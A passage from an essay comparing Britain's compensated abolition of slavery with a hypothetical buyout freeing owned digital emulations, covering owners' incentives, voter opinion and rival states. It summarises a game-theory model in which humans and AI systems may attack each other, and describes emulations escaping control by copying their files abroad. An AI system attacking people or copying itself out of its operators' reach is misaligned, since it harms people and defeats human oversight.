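If the owners refused, a government could act more easily than London could against nineteen distant colonies. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so police could seize them in a day. But the owner would hold the passwords and could delete every emulation before the police arrived. A slaveholder had little reason to kill people who were worth money to him, and by 1833 doing so would have been murder in law. An owner of emulations who expected no compensation would lose nothing by deleting them, unless the law punished deletion as severely as murder. Paying him for each emulation he handed over intact would be a ransom on Sumner's view, but it would give him a reason to keep them safe, even if he had no just claim to the money.

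Whether owners would accept a buyout also depends on their political power. *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that forced labour is often very profitable for those who control it but costly for everyone else, and that these profits create an interest group strong enough to keep the system going for a long time. The West India interest had been strong too, but its slaves were worth only about 11 per cent of a year's British output, and it had just lost many of its seats in Parliament. Southern slaveholders held an asset worth 60 per cent of a year's output and dominated their states' governments. If owners of emulations received half of national income, they could spend far more on politics than either group and would have little reason to fear abolition without payment. Owners would therefore be least likely to settle for 44 per cent of their emulations' value when emulations are worth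 the most.

### What voters would accept

Compensation needs support from people who believe that emulations should be free and are willing to pay for a peaceful end to ownership. Voters who think emulations are only software will see no reason to spend money freeing them, and voters who think they are enslaved people may see no reason to pay their enslavers. In 1833 Parliament had a majority, including Buxton, that supported emancipation and was willing to pay for it.

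Emulations might not win over so many people. Experts on digital minds expect that, within ten years of the first such minds, about half of citizens would support basic protections against harm and about a third would support wider civil rights. Former slaves helped the British abolitionists. Mary Prince, who had escaped from her owners in London, published an account of her life in 1831 that went through three printings that year. An emulation could speak to any voter with a computer, but only if her owner let her, and he could replace her with an earlier copy whenever she said something that hurt his business.

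Anger about wealth would make voters still less willing to pay. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) reprints the introduction to an article by Andy Hall of Stanford, who predicts that voters would be furious at being shut out of an AI boom. He thinks there is no populist backlash yet, but guesses that a serious one would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people clearly blamed AI. It would then be hard to pass a proposal to raise taxes by 22 per cent of output and give the money to the owners of the new workforce. The same anger would give the owners a reason to settle, because they would begin to fear getting nothing, as British slaveholders had feared.

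Ownership of emulations might be more widespread than ownership of slaves was. If pension funds held most of the companies that owned emulations, many taxpayers would receive compensation funded by their own taxes. In the extreme case, where everyone's share of the compensation bonds matched their share of the tax, the buyout would have no net cost for anyone. Widespread ownership would also leave fewer people eager to abolish ownership without compensation.

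Delaware's politicians turned down federal money for compensated emancipation because they feared that freed Black people would claim equality and the vote. People might have a similar but stronger fear of emulations, since a billion freed workers could outvote every human citizen in the country. A government could free them without giving them the vote, but then they would have no protection if a later government turned against them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* acknowledges that a state could tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights would mean very little. It argues that few governments do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who cannot vote, because both sides would lose the gains from trade. That is less reassuring for emulations whose taxes start at $90 out of every $100. If emulations did have the vote, they might cancel the bonds issued to pay their former owners,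 and the owners would know this when deciding whether to accept payment in bonds.

Voters might prefer a cheaper compromise, in which owners kept the labour but could no longer delete or torment their workers. Salib and Goldstein examine a similar bargain for AI systems, using a simple game with invented payoffs. If humans and AIs attack each other, each side gets 1,000. If humans exploit the AIs but respect some basic rights, and the AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. Neither side would gain by switching, because the AIs would get less by attacking and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone.

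This peace works if humans would gain 5,000 by attacking AIs that did not fight back. If they would gain only 3,999, they cannot give the AIs the 1,000 needed to keep the peace without falling below 3,000. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would keep the promise, because every improvement for the AIs makes humans worse off. Britain's attempt to reform slavery supports this doubt, since the colonial assemblies rejected the reforms London asked for in the 1820s. An emulation on her owner's computer would have even less power to enforce the bargain than the AIs in the game.

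### What rival states would do

If one country frees its emulations and its neighbours do not, an owner who dislikes the buyout price can send his files abroad in a few minutes and continue there. Salib similarly expects that if Congress simply gave AI systems rights, companies would either stop making them or move to another jurisdiction.

American owners used the same way out when they sold slaves from New York to the South before the free-womb law took effect. Delaware banned such sales, but a ban on exporting emulations would be much harder to enforce, because a file can cross a border unseen. Without an effective ban, the government would have to pay roughly what the owner could get abroad. He could also take the money and keep a copy in another country, so the payment would not end his ownership. Some money from the 1833 settlement could also have gone into slavery elsewhere, since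 Parliament did not clearly forbid British subjects to buy slaves in foreign countries until 1843.

Foreign competition would also threaten the tax. If freed workers had to pay $90 of a $100 wage toward the debt, owners abroad could profitably hire out the same kind of worker for anything above $10, so customers would switch to them. The freed workers would lose their jobs, and the government would still owe the debt with no wages left to tax. A tax on land would still bring in money, although land would also lose value if much of the economy moved away.

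Britain protected its freed colonies from slave-grown sugar with a much higher duty on foreign sugar. Customs officers could tell where a barrel of sugar came from, but nobody could tell from a legal contract or a piece of software whether a free or an owned emulation had written it. A government could require foreign suppliers to prove that their workers were free, but it would need inspectors in the other country's data centres to check the proof.

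Some rivals might give up ownership on their own if free workers proved more productive. *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that this would be true of AI systems, because workers who keep what they earn have reason to work hard and invent things. It cites Russia, where output rose by nearly 18 per cent after the end of serfdom. Its main example supposes that free AIs eventually consume half of all resources, so humans gain only once freedom has made the economy more than twice as large as it would have been without it. If freedom raised growth from 5 to 7 per cent a year, that would take about 37 years, and a rival government might not wait that long. Gangs of slaves on American plantations also worked faster than free farmers, which suggests that owned workers could do some jobs more cheaply.

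A free country could also weaken ownership abroad by accepting escaped emulations. When a slave ran away to free territory, the owner lost a worker, and in Maryland so many had left by 1863 that the rest were hardly worth keeping. An emulation escapes by copying her file to a computer elsewhere, so her owner may still have the original working for him. He would then lose only indirectly, because the free copy could offer his customers the same skills at a lower price.

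Governments could try to act together. In 1817 Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 for a treaty to end its slave trade. The trade became illegal in 1820, but smugglers kept landing Africans in Cuba until the 1860s, and local officials often took bribes to ignore them. British warships could stop slave ships at sea, but an agreement about emulations would depend on each country inspecting its own computers. A country that did so carelessly would attract the owners whom the others had driven out.
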